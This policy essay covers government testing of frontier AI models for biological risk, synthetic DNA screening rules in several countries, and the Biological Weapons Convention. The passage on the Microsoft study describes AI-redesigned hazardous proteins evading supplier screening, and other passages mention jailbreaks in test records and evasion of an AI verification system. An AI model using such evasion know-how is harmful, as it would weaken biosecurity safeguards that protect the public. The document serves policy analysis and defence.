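In 2023 Rocco Casagrande, a scientist and former UN weapons inspector, carried a sealed container of a dozen test tubes into the building beside the White House's West Wing to brief officials on AI and pandemics. He said a chatbot had told him which ingredients to gather for a deadly pathogen, according to a RAND commentary. The warning reached senior officials because an expert with the right contacts delivered it himself.

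Since then, governments have created institutes that routinely look for such abilities. The institutes are meant to combine the companies' knowledge of their models with the governments' knowledge of terrorists.

The US government does most of this work through CAISI, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its earlier ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Companies often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that testers can measure a model's knowledge as well as its refusals. Specialists from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, and the agreements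 allow tests in classified settings. An official who has seen secret intelligence can therefore ask a model questions based on that intelligence without telling the company why.

These arrangements are voluntary, so a company can leave them. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported that CAISI still had no permanent basis in law, although some members of Congress had drafted a bill to provide one. Without that basis, a future administration can close the office.

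Governments can also share what they know with companies without revealing secrets. In 2025 Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration developed a filter that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from innocent ones. The agency supplied a list of warning signs it could share and tested the filter on invented conversations, so Anthropic did not have to hand over real customer conversations. Biology is harder because far more people have legitimate reasons to ask about viruses than about nuclear weapons, but a health or intelligence agency could write a similar list.

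Britain and the United States agreed in April 2024 that their AI safety institutes would work together. Later that year the two institutes jointly tested a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and both tests covered biology. UK AISI's own arrangements with companies are also voluntary.

In September 2026, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give UK AISI their newest models until American agencies had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. This block on early British access ended in October. A senior official told Politico that the United States wanted to secure its own systems before it let partners see the models. UK AISI had already tested GPT-6 Astra, but Anthropic did not provide Claude Mythos 5.1, saying it was available only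 to a set of American organisations. Earlier in the year, the government had stopped Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) described the withdrawal of the request as a sign of a softer American stance on international work on AI safety. Concern about hacking, not biology, seems to have prompted the request. But it would also have delayed any British test of the same model's biological abilities, because an institute can't test a model it doesn't have. Anthropic appears to have followed the request, although it had no stated legal force.

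### Overlapping duties and gaps

A US executive order of June 2026 gives other agencies a part in testing by setting up a classified process to measure what AI models can do in cyberattacks. Developers that take part give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to selected partners. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. She proposes that independent research centres with government funding and secure facilities check the assessments.

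The National Security Agency and CAISI may therefore examine the same model in the weeks before its release, while biology testing depends on CAISI's voluntary agreements. A company could have to answer similar questions from two offices that use different standards. The White House has not helped allies follow the process. It completed a voluntary framework for testing models in August but had not released it publicly, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

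British duties are also spread among several bodies. The new AI Biosecurity Lab will be an independent non-profit, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). It will work with UKHSA, the Animal and Plant Health Agency and the government's defence laboratory. This will bring AI companies and health agencies into regular contact, which has been rare in both Britain and the United States. But the lab will work on outbreaks and medicines, so an AI company worried about a customer would still have to find the right person in MI5 or the police.

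Neither country has the central system that RAND has in mind, a public body whose job is to combine intelligence about terrorists with reports of suspicious accounts and unusual purchases. That body would need biologists, officers with security clearance, and legal authority to hold commercial data. It would also need the companies' trust, which an office that cannot punish them would earn more easily. One model is American aviation, where pilots report near misses to NASA, which does not regulate airlines, and the regulator generally doesn't punish unintentional mistakes that they report. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), a study of nine reporting systems in other safety-critical industries, treats whether a regulator or another body should receive reports as one of the main decisions in designing a system for AI.

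### The network of institutes

The United States and Britain cooperate with other governments through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and changed its name in December 2025, when Britain became its coordinator. The other members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea.

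The new name describes its work accurately. The members met in Seoul in the summer of 2026, around the time they finished their first joint guidance on testing AI models. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance covers how to choose tests, make results comparable and get a model to perform as well as it can. In biological testing, two institutes may disagree about how dangerous the same model is only because one gave it search tools and several attempts while the other allowed a single attempt without tools.

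Little of the network's published work is specific to biology, and none of it deals with warnings about people. Even the work on common methods is partly political. After CAISI hosted the members in San Diego in December 2025, NIST (2026) said it would use the network's discussions to advocate for US interests. The network can help one government understand another's test results, but a government that learned of a plot would still need its police or intelligence channels.

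The German Marshall Fund's *Biological Intelligence in the AI Era*, which draws on a roundtable of specialists, describes cooperation across borders and sectors as insufficient. Much of the data and expertise needed to spot a biological threat is now in private hands. One speaker wanted governments to treat biological intelligence as a separate discipline, with its own funding and international data agreements. He runs a company in the field and could benefit, but such agreements would meet a need that the network of institutes does not.

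### Test results that could help an attacker

More sharing also means more copies of dangerous information. The record of a biological test of an AI model may contain expert questions, correct answers, the model's advice and the jailbreak used to obtain it. An attacker who stole the record would have the help that the test was meant to detect. Even a short public summary can do some harm if it reveals which model is most useful for which task.

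The risk of a leak grows with the number of organisations that hold the material. If each has a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 10% with ten holders and about 40% with fifty. A network of ten members would soon approach fifty holders if each member passed the material to several agencies at home.

Most recipients of a warning don't need every detail of the test behind it. A minister who must decide whether to restrict a model needs to know whether it crossed an agreed threshold and how confident the testers are. An institute in another country also needs the method and scores to compare them with its own. Only the people who repeat the test or repair the safeguard need the questions and answers. The Canadian AI Safety Institute recommends being open about a test's purpose and method but holding back sensitive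 biological data and details of jailbreaks, which it calls "selective disclosure".

Guerra proposes a similar system for biological data. She told Axios that governments should pay for large collections of data to help cure diseases, but reserve the data most open to misuse for legitimate scientists. This can slow research, because somebody has to decide who is legitimate. A small company or a scientist in a poorer country may have to wait for approval that a well-known university laboratory will get easily.

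The usual solution for the most dangerous material is to have evaluators with security clearance examine it in secure rooms, which CAISI's agreements allow. Clearance works well within one country and among close allies, but it excludes most of the world's scientists, including some of the best virologists. It can also prevent the people responsible for a safeguard from learning exactly how it failed.

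Summaries are safer to share than full test results but harder to check. A foreign government that hears only that a model is "above the threshold" has to trust the institute that tested it, and may suspect a commercial or political motive. Two institutes could reduce that suspicion by testing the same model separately and exchanging only their conclusions. If they agreed, other governments would have reason to believe them without seeing the test questions. The joint tests of 2024 came close to this, and the dispute of September 2026 put such checks at risk.

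The objection therefore supports controlling who sees the details, but does little to justify sharing nothing. It applies less to warnings about people, because an investigator needs to know who the user is and why the company is worried, but seldom needs the dangerous parts of the conversation.

### How to tell whether sharing works

The success of shared warnings is hard to measure, because an attack that never happens leaves little evidence that a warning prevented it. Counts of meetings, agreements and evaluations are easy to publish but measure only activity. CAISI's total of more than 40 evaluations, for example, doesn't measure how often a company changed a model because of one.

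A drill would be more informative. With the companies' consent, a government could create a fictional plotter who opens accounts with two AI companies, places a harmless order with a supplier and appears to live in an allied country. Few of the people involved would know it was an exercise. The organisers could then record whether either company noticed, how long a warning took to reach an investigator, whether anyone linked the two accounts and the order to the same person, and when the ally was told. They should also include several fictional scientists with innocent reasons for similar behaviour, because otherwise a system that flags everyone would pass.

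Real cases can also provide evidence. Each year, an agency could publish how many warnings it received from AI companies, how many led to an investigation, how many concerned innocent people and how long each step took, without naming anyone. It could also tell companies which types of warning had been useful. This should make their later warnings more accurate, and anyone could use the published figures to check whether it had.

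The most useful measure of model testing is whether findings arrive in time to affect a decision. Institutes could record how many days before release they received each model, whether they had the version without safeguards, and whether the developer fixed what they found. A good record would include cases where an allied institute found something the first had missed. Without such cases, a government might reasonably conclude that its own tests were enough.

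## Whether controls on synthetic DNA can be made common

Checking what somebody buys can stop an attack even if no AI company or police force has noticed the buyer. Synthetic DNA is the purchase specialists most often want governments to control. Scientists order it online by sending a company a sequence as a text file, and the company makes the matching molecule and ships it. In synthesis screening, makers of synthetic DNA or RNA check what a customer has ordered and who the customer is.

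Many companies have voluntarily screened synthetic DNA orders for years, and in November 2026 the United States made screening a condition of federal research funding. Most other countries have weaker rules or none. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* points out that no binding global standard requires all suppliers to run the same checks. How closely an order is checked can therefore depend more on where the customer places it than on what they are ordering.

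### Why synthetic DNA

AI models produce information, but an attacker needs a physical organism. Christine Wormuth of NTI describes obtaining synthetic DNA as the point where "digital ideas become physical reality". A check at that point works the same way whether the buyer used a chatbot, a design tool or no AI. It also works against users of open-weight models, whom no AI company can monitor.

An order for DNA is unusually informative. *How to secure the DNA supply chain*, a plan from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, notes that an order reveals both what the customer wants and who the customer is. A few companies also make most of the world's supply, so a government has far fewer firms to regulate than if it tried to control ordinary laboratory equipment.

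Screening cannot stop an attacker who does not need synthetic DNA. Aum Shinrikyo did not use any, and according to the FBI, neither did the sender of the anthrax letters. Discussing the new American rules, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University said that scientists have many ways to alter DNA without making it from scratch, and that vaccines and hospital preparedness deserve more money. Her comments appear in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the journal Science.

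### The two checks

In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Jason Gammack, whose company makes synthetic DNA, describes how companies like his screen orders. Software compares each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a worrying match, called a sequence of concern, the company looks into the customer, the customer's institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

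The company needs both checks because whether a sequence is dangerous can depend on who orders it. A vaccine developer, for example, may have to order part of a harmful virus. The sequence check identifies the few orders that need an explanation, and the customer check establishes whether the customer has a good reason for ordering.

Companies began to organise these checks after several embarrassing episodes. In one, in 2006, a commercial supplier sold a fragment of DNA from a notorious virus without properly vetting the buyer. The leading suppliers then formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members follow a common screening protocol. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) recounts that screening remained largely voluntary for decades, and that the US government issued guidance only twice, ten years apart.

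A voluntary system puts careful companies at a disadvantage. Screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally means turning a customer away, so a supplier that skips it can charge less and deliver faster. Jacob Beal and Tessa Alexanian call this a collective action problem in *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers*. Unlike the landowners in Hirshleifer's sea wall example, a supplier that neglects screening gains business, while the public bears nearly all of the added risk. Assurance that everyone else will screen is therefore not enough to make a supplier do the same, and the careful suppliers want a law to require screening.

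Controls on synthetic DNA have influential support. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress for mandatory screening and recordkeeping. Nobel laureates, former security officials and executives of American DNA manufacturers also signed, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), which helped to organise the letter. The signatories called screening one of the most effective and least restrictive measures available, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. The AI companies have an interest in this view, because other firms would have to do the screening. The DNA manufacturers' support is more telling, since they would bear the cost, although most of the manufacturers represented presumably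 screen already and would welcome a law that makes their competitors do the same.

### The American policy of November 2026

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued its National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening. ("Nucleic acid" covers both DNA and RNA.) President Trump had ordered a new policy in May 2025 with a 90-day deadline, so it arrived 15 months late. It takes effect in stages and will apply in full from October 2027.

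The policy binds anyone who receives federal money for life-science research, directly or through another institution. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that these researchers may buy synthetic DNA, RNA and the machines that make them only from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier has to:

- screen orders with software that NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has verified;
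- verify its customers;
- report flagged orders;
- keep records for at least eight years.

NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern, and test suppliers and their software with simulated suspicious orders. Under the previous framework, from 2024, suppliers largely attested to their own compliance.

The penalties fall on the researchers who buy the DNA. Because compliance is a condition of payment, a false statement about it can lead to a case under the False Claims Act, the American law against defrauding the government. Violators can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university. Universities therefore have a strong reason to control what their laboratories buy. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology welcomed the policy but expects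 it to give university biosafety officers much more work.

Private companies, privately funded laboratories and individuals fall outside the policy. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. President Trump's order was meant to cover that research too, but an executive policy that relies on grant conditions cannot easily reach people who receive no grants. The White House says only that agencies should apply the policy in a way that encourages screening of all orders.

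Congress could close this gap. A Senate bill, S. 3741, would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require every gene synthesis provider to screen orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. NTI wants Congress to merge it with a House bill, H.R. 10197, and to cover resellers and sales to foreign customers. A law would also be more durable than the November policy, which a later president can rewrite.

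### Rules in other countries

Britain has the broadest guidance. The science department published it on 8 October 2024 for all British users and suppliers, including resellers and manufacturers of DNA-making machines. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* compares it with American practice. Under the guidance, suppliers should verify the customer's identity for every order and ask customers to update their details every 18 months. For some sequences, they should also ask for proof that the customer is legally permitted to hold them. The guidance is voluntary, but the American advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) reports that the government has said it will consider making screening mandatory.

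The European Commission has included screening in its proposed Biotech Act, which is mainly meant to strengthen Europe's biotechnology industry. *Closing the implementation gap* lists preventing misuse among the Act's general aims, alongside competitiveness and manufacturing. The EU will have no uniform screening requirement until the Act becomes law, and its members' rules currently differ. According to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, France has added synthetic DNA to its lists of regulated organisms and toxins but has not told suppliers how to screen orders. The same article describes a gap in Singapore, where the export control law covers synthetic DNA but the law on domestic use lists only natural pathogens.

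China's Biosecurity Law, in force since 2021, regulates biotechnology research in general and requires buyers to register listed equipment and biological materials. It does not itself set out a procedure for checking DNA orders and customers. Mandatory screening does have respectable support in China, where the arms control association joined NTI in calling for it.

The closest thing to a common rule is ISO 20688-2, which the International Organization for Standardization published in 2024. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* calls it the first globally negotiated technical standard for screening orders of synthetic DNA. Countries do not have to adopt it, but a government can write it into law and a customer can require it in a contract.

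| Rule | Who is covered | Does it bind? | Who enforces it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US national policy, 2026 | Researchers with federal life-science funding and, through them, their suppliers | Yes, in full from October 2027 | Funding agencies and the courts; NIST tests suppliers |
| US Senate bill S. 3741 | All gene synthesis providers | Only if Congress passes it | Commerce Department |
| EU Biotech Act | Depends on the final text | Only if the EU adopts it | Depends on the final text |
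| UK guidance, 2024 | All users and suppliers in Britain | No | Nobody |
| China's Biosecurity Law, 2021 | Biotechnology research in general | Yes, but without a specific screening procedure | Government departments |
| ISO 20688-2, 2024 | Suppliers that choose to follow it | Only where a law or contract requires it | Whoever requires it |
| Gene Synthesis Consortium protocol | Member companies | No | Members, informally |

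The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) works to make these rules compatible. It offers suppliers free screening software called the Common Mechanism, along with materials for checking customers, and leads a consortium on common standards. A company in a country with no rules can therefore run much the same checks as one in California, but IBBIS cannot compel anyone to use the software.

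Economic pressure may spread screening faster than diplomacy. Hopkins argues that American conditions for market access could lead suppliers abroad to adopt screening without a treaty. *Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, cites an estimate that North America accounts for about 55% of the DNA synthesis market. A foreign manufacturer that wants to sell to American universities will need certification, and may find it simpler to screen all its orders than to run two systems. A small supplier that sells only in its own region has no such incentive. Other governments may also be reluctant to let an American agency decide which sequences their companies treat as dangerous. They would more easily accept an international standard, and Hopkins recommends that the United States align its rules with ISO's.

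### The flaw that Microsoft found

Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and two colleagues used AI to redesign a hazardous protein while preparing for a workshop at an October 2023 meeting on AI safety, held by the University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design. They sent the sequences to four DNA synthesis companies to see whether screening would catch them. Nearly all of the potentially harmful sequences passed, according to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper.

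The software checked for resemblance to known threats, and AI had made the sequences look different. Greg McKelvey, who then led biosecurity work at the White House's National Security Council, came to the workshop and advised the researchers not to distribute the paper. They kept the details confidential while they worked with suppliers and makers of screening software on a fix.

The larger study that followed tested more than 75,000 AI-generated variants of hazardous proteins, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) presented the results in Science on 2 October 2025, after suppliers had begun using the corrected software. The trade site GlobalSpec reported that the screening tools caught 97% of the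 most dangerous sequences in a second trial.

The remaining 3% does not measure how many working weapons could get through. The sequences were computer predictions, and the researchers did not know how the resulting proteins would behave in reality, so some might have been harmless. The test also covered only single proteins, which are much simpler than a virus that can spread between people.

The case is an encouraging example of cooperation. Competing companies, a biosecurity non-profit and a White House official dealt with a sensitive flaw without a treaty or a leak. But conditions were favourable. The researchers who found the flaw wanted to repair it and knew whom to contact. Only a few organisations had to act, and each could change its own software without asking a government. The fix did nothing about suppliers that don't screen.

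Two years passed between the workshop and publication. Correcting the problem took less time, but outside scientists could not examine it until publication. Two years is a long time in AI development, and someone who finds a future flaw might not want to keep it quiet. NIST's new role could help, because it gives researchers an official body to approach and gives that body some influence over every certified supplier. The policy provides no such body for suppliers outside the American system.

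### Lists that fall out of date

The Microsoft case supports a wider objection that a list of known dangers becomes less useful as AI gets better at designing dangers that are not on it. Gammack, who wants mandatory screening, concedes that comparing sequences with known pathogens and toxins is less reliable when the sequences have been redesigned. An expert who commented on the study for Britain's Science Media Centre said it would be a significant future challenge to predict whether proteins that no one has yet made would be dangerous.

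One answer is to judge a sequence by what it does instead of what it resembles. A company can easily check whether a sequence matches one on a list, but working out its function takes biological judgement, and two companies may reasonably disagree. The American government had planned to move towards screening by function on 13 October 2026, under the second stage of its 2024 framework. Eleven days before that deadline, Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, objected that officials had still not issued the guidance companies needed to apply the standard. The new policy replaced the framework about three weeks after the deadline.

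Regular updates are a more practical response. NIST will maintain the American list and the method for deciding what belongs on it, and NTI wants a law requiring testing against AI-designed sequences. The November policy calls for a review at least every four years, which is slow compared with the pace of AI. NTI proposes reviewing the binding rules every two years. Technical updates to the list and software would have to be much more frequent, and NIST's work on them depends on funding Congress has not yet guaranteed.

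Even committed supporters of screening no longer assume that updates will be enough. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, which explains the plans of the biosecurity non-profit Sentinel Bio, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) write that many current screening procedures may need further correction because of recent advances in AI agents and laboratory methods. They remain optimistic about new software, but accept that screening could become less robust than they had hoped, and say they would then give it lower priority. This admission carries weight because Alexanian has spent years promoting screening, and also worked on the Science study and helped build the Common Mechanism.

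Screening lists go out of date, which is a reason to combine screening with other measures and to put more weight on customer checks. Redesigning a protein does not give a buyer a real laboratory or a believable research project. It is therefore useful to follow the British recommendation and verify the customer on every order, even when the software raises no alarm.

### Machines that make DNA in the laboratory

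Some laboratories can now make their own DNA with a benchtop synthesiser instead of ordering it, so no supplier examines each sequence before it is made. The 2024 American framework covered the sale of these machines but not each use of them.

Under the new policy, a machine may run only jobs that a verified screening system has authorised, and NIST will set conditions for limited offline use. This would subject the machine to the same check as a commercial order. The requirement covers only new machines. The policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy back older models, so many unscreened machines will remain in use.

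A common international rule would help, because manufacturers would rather build one version of a machine than several. If the main markets all required built-in screening, manufacturers would have little reason to make a version without it. Few people work on DNA synthesis security. IFP counts fewer than 50 who do so full-time, and Monrad and colleagues say that, as far as they can tell, nobody in the world works full-time on securing benchtop machines.

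### Costs and trade secrets

Small suppliers have reason to worry about cost, because much of the expense of checking an order doesn't depend on the order's price. For illustration, a $10 check adds 5% to the price of a $200 order, but 20% if the price of the DNA falls to $50. Jaime Yassif of NTI warned that this growing burden was straining the voluntary model as DNA became cheaper.

A mandate could hurt small companies more than large ones, which can spread the cost of lawyers and specialists over many sales. AEI disputes this, citing low-cost screening tools and a market with many competing firms. It argues that a uniform standard would protect competition, though its analysis draws on interviews with companies and scientists who had already spoken in favour of legislation. Free software reduces the cost of checking sequences, but it helps much less with a flagged order, because somebody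 still has to call a university and decide whether the answer is convincing. Governments could pay for a shared service to investigate flagged orders for small suppliers.

Customers are more concerned about confidentiality. A drug company's DNA order may reveal a product it has not yet patented, and under the American policy suppliers will keep records for at least eight years. Suppliers can avoid sending every design to an outside company by using screening software that can run on their own computers, such as the Common Mechanism. But reports of flagged orders will go to federal authorities such as the FBI, so the government will receive some confidential research even when the customer has done nothing wrong.

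Confidentiality also makes it hard for suppliers to share data. Each company knows only what a customer has bought from it, so weak signals are hard to pool, as they are with AI accounts. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the White House science office to work with industry on a way for suppliers to share data about potentially malicious customers. Hopkins's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* proposes that NIST designate a third party, inside or outside government, to do this. Suppliers would report suspicious orders to the third party's database, and it would look for patterns. No supplier could search the database or see what a customer had bought from a rival.

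That arrangement would protect trade secrets from competitors, but customers would have to trust the third party, which would hold a valuable collection of secrets. Hopkins expects that Congress would need to fund it. An international version would be harder still, since a European company might refuse to store its designs in the United States, and an American one would certainly object to storing them in China. National databases that exchange only alerts about particular customers are more realistic.

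### How much of the market is screened

Members of the Gene Synthesis Consortium hold an estimated 80% of the global market, and Yassif infers from this that roughly one order in five goes unscreened. The inferred figure is rough because some companies outside the consortium may screen orders, and because the companies that don't screen could have a different share of orders than of sales. It is also several years old, since Yassif gave it while NTI was still developing the Common Mechanism.

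A simple calculation indicates where improvement would help most. Let s be the share of the market that screens and d the share of dangerous sequences that the software detects. If a hostile buyer chooses a supplier at random, in proportion to market share, the chance F that the order raises an alarm is:

F = s × d

With s at 80% and d at 97%, as in the second Microsoft trial, F is about 78%. Perfect software would raise F to 80%, while having every supplier use the existing software would raise it to 97%. Extending the checks to more suppliers would therefore achieve far more than improving them at companies that already screen. The advantage is even greater if the buyer knows which suppliers to approach, as in the weakest-link example. The calculation would change if design tools improved enough to push the detection rate well below 97%.

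IFP's plan, which Sentinel Bio is following, sets goals for 2030. More than 80% of companies that sell synthetic DNA or benchtop machines should screen both orders and customers, and 90% of suppliers should identify sequences of concern in realistic tests. The first goal is more demanding than the current 80% figure suggests because it counts companies rather than sales, and a few large firms can hold most of the market while dozens of small ones do no screening. The plan also aims to keep DNA cheap and easy to obtain for legitimate customers, and to prevent hostile buyers from learning which suppliers have weak screening. To meet this last aim, governments would have to publish overall results without naming the companies that failed.

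The best evidence that common rules work would come from testing suppliers in several countries. Governments could authorise a trusted body such as IBBIS to place identical simulated orders with American, British, European and Chinese companies. Some orders would appear to come from plausible scientists, and others from customers with no good explanation. If the rules were common, an order that raised an alarm in Boston would also raise one in Shenzhen, and honest customers would wait about as long in either place. The same body could record how long each supplier took to install a fix after someone found a new flaw.

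## Whether rival states can agree on biological risks from AI

The United States, China and Russia already belong to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), along with more than 180 other countries, but they do not trust one another to comply with it. A proposal for a new agreement on AI and biology has to take into account the treaty's record, which includes an enormous secret breach and a failed attempt to add inspections.

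### A ban without inspectors

The BWC opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975. NTI's *The Next 50 Years* (2025) describes it as the first multilateral disarmament treaty to ban production of an entire category of weapons. Members may not develop, produce, acquire, transfer or stockpile biological weapons.

Article I of the treaty covers any biological agent or toxin, "whatever their origin or method of production", in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, instead of listing forbidden organisms. The same culture can therefore be legal in a vaccine factory and illegal in a weapons plant. *The INTENT Framework* (2025), a report on how to apply this definition, concludes that the definition needs no revision for new technology. An organism designed with AI for hostile purposes is already illegal. According to the report, the weak point is that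 malicious intent is very hard to prove, which is why the treaty has no verification mechanism.

There is a historical reason too. The Soviet Union opposed inspections when governments negotiated the treaty, and Western governments thought biological weapons had little military value and would be hard to verify anyway. A member that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. Russia complained in 2022, alleging that American-backed laboratories in Ukraine were working on weapons. China alone voted with Russia for an investigation. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. WHO and its counterparts for food and animal health can supply expert information about a suspicious outbreak, but UNIDIR's *Compliance & Enforcement in the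 Biological Weapons Regime* (2023) points out that this does not amount to a ruling on compliance. (UNIDIR is the UN's disarmament research institute.)

The Soviet Union helped to draft the Biological Weapons Convention, signed it and then expanded its own weapons programme, much of it through Biopreparat. Other governments suspected this but had no right to inspect Soviet facilities. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme only in 1992.

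### The failed protocol and the working group

In 1995 members of the Biological Weapons Convention began to negotiate a protocol that would have required governments to declare relevant sites, allowed visits and investigations, and created an organisation to carry them out. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. The Bush administration argued that inspectors would not catch a determined cheat but would expose commercial secrets and American work on biological defence. Some other governments also objected, especially over export controls. That December the United States asked a members' conference to end the negotiators' mandate, and the conference adjourned for a year.

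The American argument gave good reason to doubt that inspections could find every hidden laboratory, but it was a weaker case for having no inspections. A small group of scientists might escape notice, but a programme as large as the Soviet one would have had much more trouble hiding from inspectors who could visit its institutes and question their staff.

Members hardly discussed verification again for two decades. At their review conference in 2022, allegations of weapons research prevented them from agreeing on the customary review of each article, according to GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva. They did set up a Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention, which spent three days on verification and compliance in December 2023. James Revill, who heads UNIDIR's work on weapons of mass destruction, found the discussion constructive in *How the Biological Weapons Convention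 could verify treaty compliance* (2024). He noted that governments may now be able to use public data and microbial forensics, the tracing of an organism to its source, in ways that the negotiators of the 1990s could not. He also saw a gap between what the technology allows and what members think about verification.

The working group held its ninth session in August 2026. It has to make recommendations in seven areas, including verification, national laws and help for a country under attack. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that delegates made progress on a proposed mechanism for reviewing science and technology, including how often it would report. This mechanism is the part of the group's work most relevant to AI, because the treaty has no standing scientific body to advise members on what a new design tool can do.

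Delegates remained far apart on transfer controls. Some governments want easier access to biological materials, technology and expertise for peaceful purposes, while others insist on their right to refuse exports that could contribute to weapons. AI makes this old dispute harder to settle because a restriction that one government considers a safeguard may deny another country's scientists a useful research tool.

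The group has five days at its tenth and last session, in December 2026, to finish its report for the 2027 review conference. Members decide by consensus, so a single government can block the result. Even if the group succeeds, it is much more likely to produce a source of scientific advice than a system of inspections.

### Resolution 1540

The BWC mainly governs states, although it also requires each member to ban biological weapons on its own territory. UN Security Council Resolution 1540 deals directly with non-state actors, and it binds all UN members, including those outside the BWC. The Council adopted it unanimously in April 2004, soon after the exposure of a Pakistani scientist's network for selling nuclear technology.

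The resolution bars governments from supporting non-state actors who seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It also requires governments to pass and enforce laws against such activity, secure the relevant materials and control their export. A non-state actor is any person or organisation acting without a state's lawful authority, so the resolution covers both a cult like Aum Shinrikyo and a lone scientist who misuses a government laboratory.

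UN Security Council Resolution 1540 is the best evidence that rivals can agree on terrorism, because China, Russia and the United States all voted for it. But its committee only collects reports from governments and matches requests for help with offers. It cannot inspect a laboratory or punish a government that does nothing. Governments also choose their own laws, so two countries can both claim to comply even if only one checks who buys synthetic DNA.

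How much of AI the resolution covers depends largely on national decisions. It covers technology as well as materials and equipment, but only items that a treaty, an export control arrangement or a national list already includes. If a government puts a biological design tool on its control list, the resolution obliges it to control that tool, but a neighbour that hasn't listed the tool has no such duty. The committee could still encourage governments to adopt common rules for synthesis screening without a new treaty.

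### Trump's proposal for verification by AI

On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the BWC through "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The offer was striking because the United States had ended the negotiations of 2001. In the speech, Trump did not explain what the system would examine, who would run it or what would happen after an alarm. No detailed public design appears to have followed. The progress NTI reported from the August 2026 session was on scientific advice.

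Much of the difficulty would be obtaining data. An AI system could search satellite images, scientific papers, patents, job advertisements and trade statistics, which are mostly public, but the most revealing records are private, such as a laboratory's purchases, DNA orders and inventory of organisms. Governments that feared for their commercial secrets in 2001 would have the same objection to putting these records in an international database. The International Science Council's *Strengthening compliance and verification under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025) describes lists of pathogens and inspections of facilities as increasingly inadequate for today's biotechnology. If that is right, a useful system would need a wider range of data, and more governments would have information they wanted to withhold.

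The system would also have very few examples to learn from. Suppose its designers had good records of three secret weapons programmes, those of the Soviet Union, Iraq and South Africa, and the system recognised all three. If its true chance of recognising a programme is p, the chance of getting all three right is p³. Even with p as low as 37%, that would happen about one time in 20:

0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37 ≈ 0.05

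By the usual statistical standard, a system that detected all three programmes it was tested on could still miss almost two-thirds of all programmes. The real uncertainty would be greater, because the next programme might not resemble any of those three, and a government that knew what the system looked for could change its behaviour.

False accusations would be at least as damaging. In NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit*, Nathan Paxton, who works on biological policy at NTI, calls biological tools a near-ideal example of dual-use technology because using them reveals almost nothing about the user's intent. Scientists who test vaccines and those who make weapons both need dangerous organisms and may use the same software to study them.

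*The INTENT Framework* tries to avoid this problem by looking at an institution's circumstances. Its indicators cover technical risk, executive oversight, negligence and transparency. A laboratory that handles dangerous organisms, reports to the military and publishes little would deserve more questions than a university department that publishes everything. But some American and British biodefence laboratories also fit the first description. To be a system "everyone can trust", it would have to apply the same standard to every country and so flag some of its sponsor's own sites.

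China would be unlikely to accept an accusation from an American AI system unless Chinese scientists could examine the system's code and training data. But scientists with that access would also learn how to avoid setting off an alarm.

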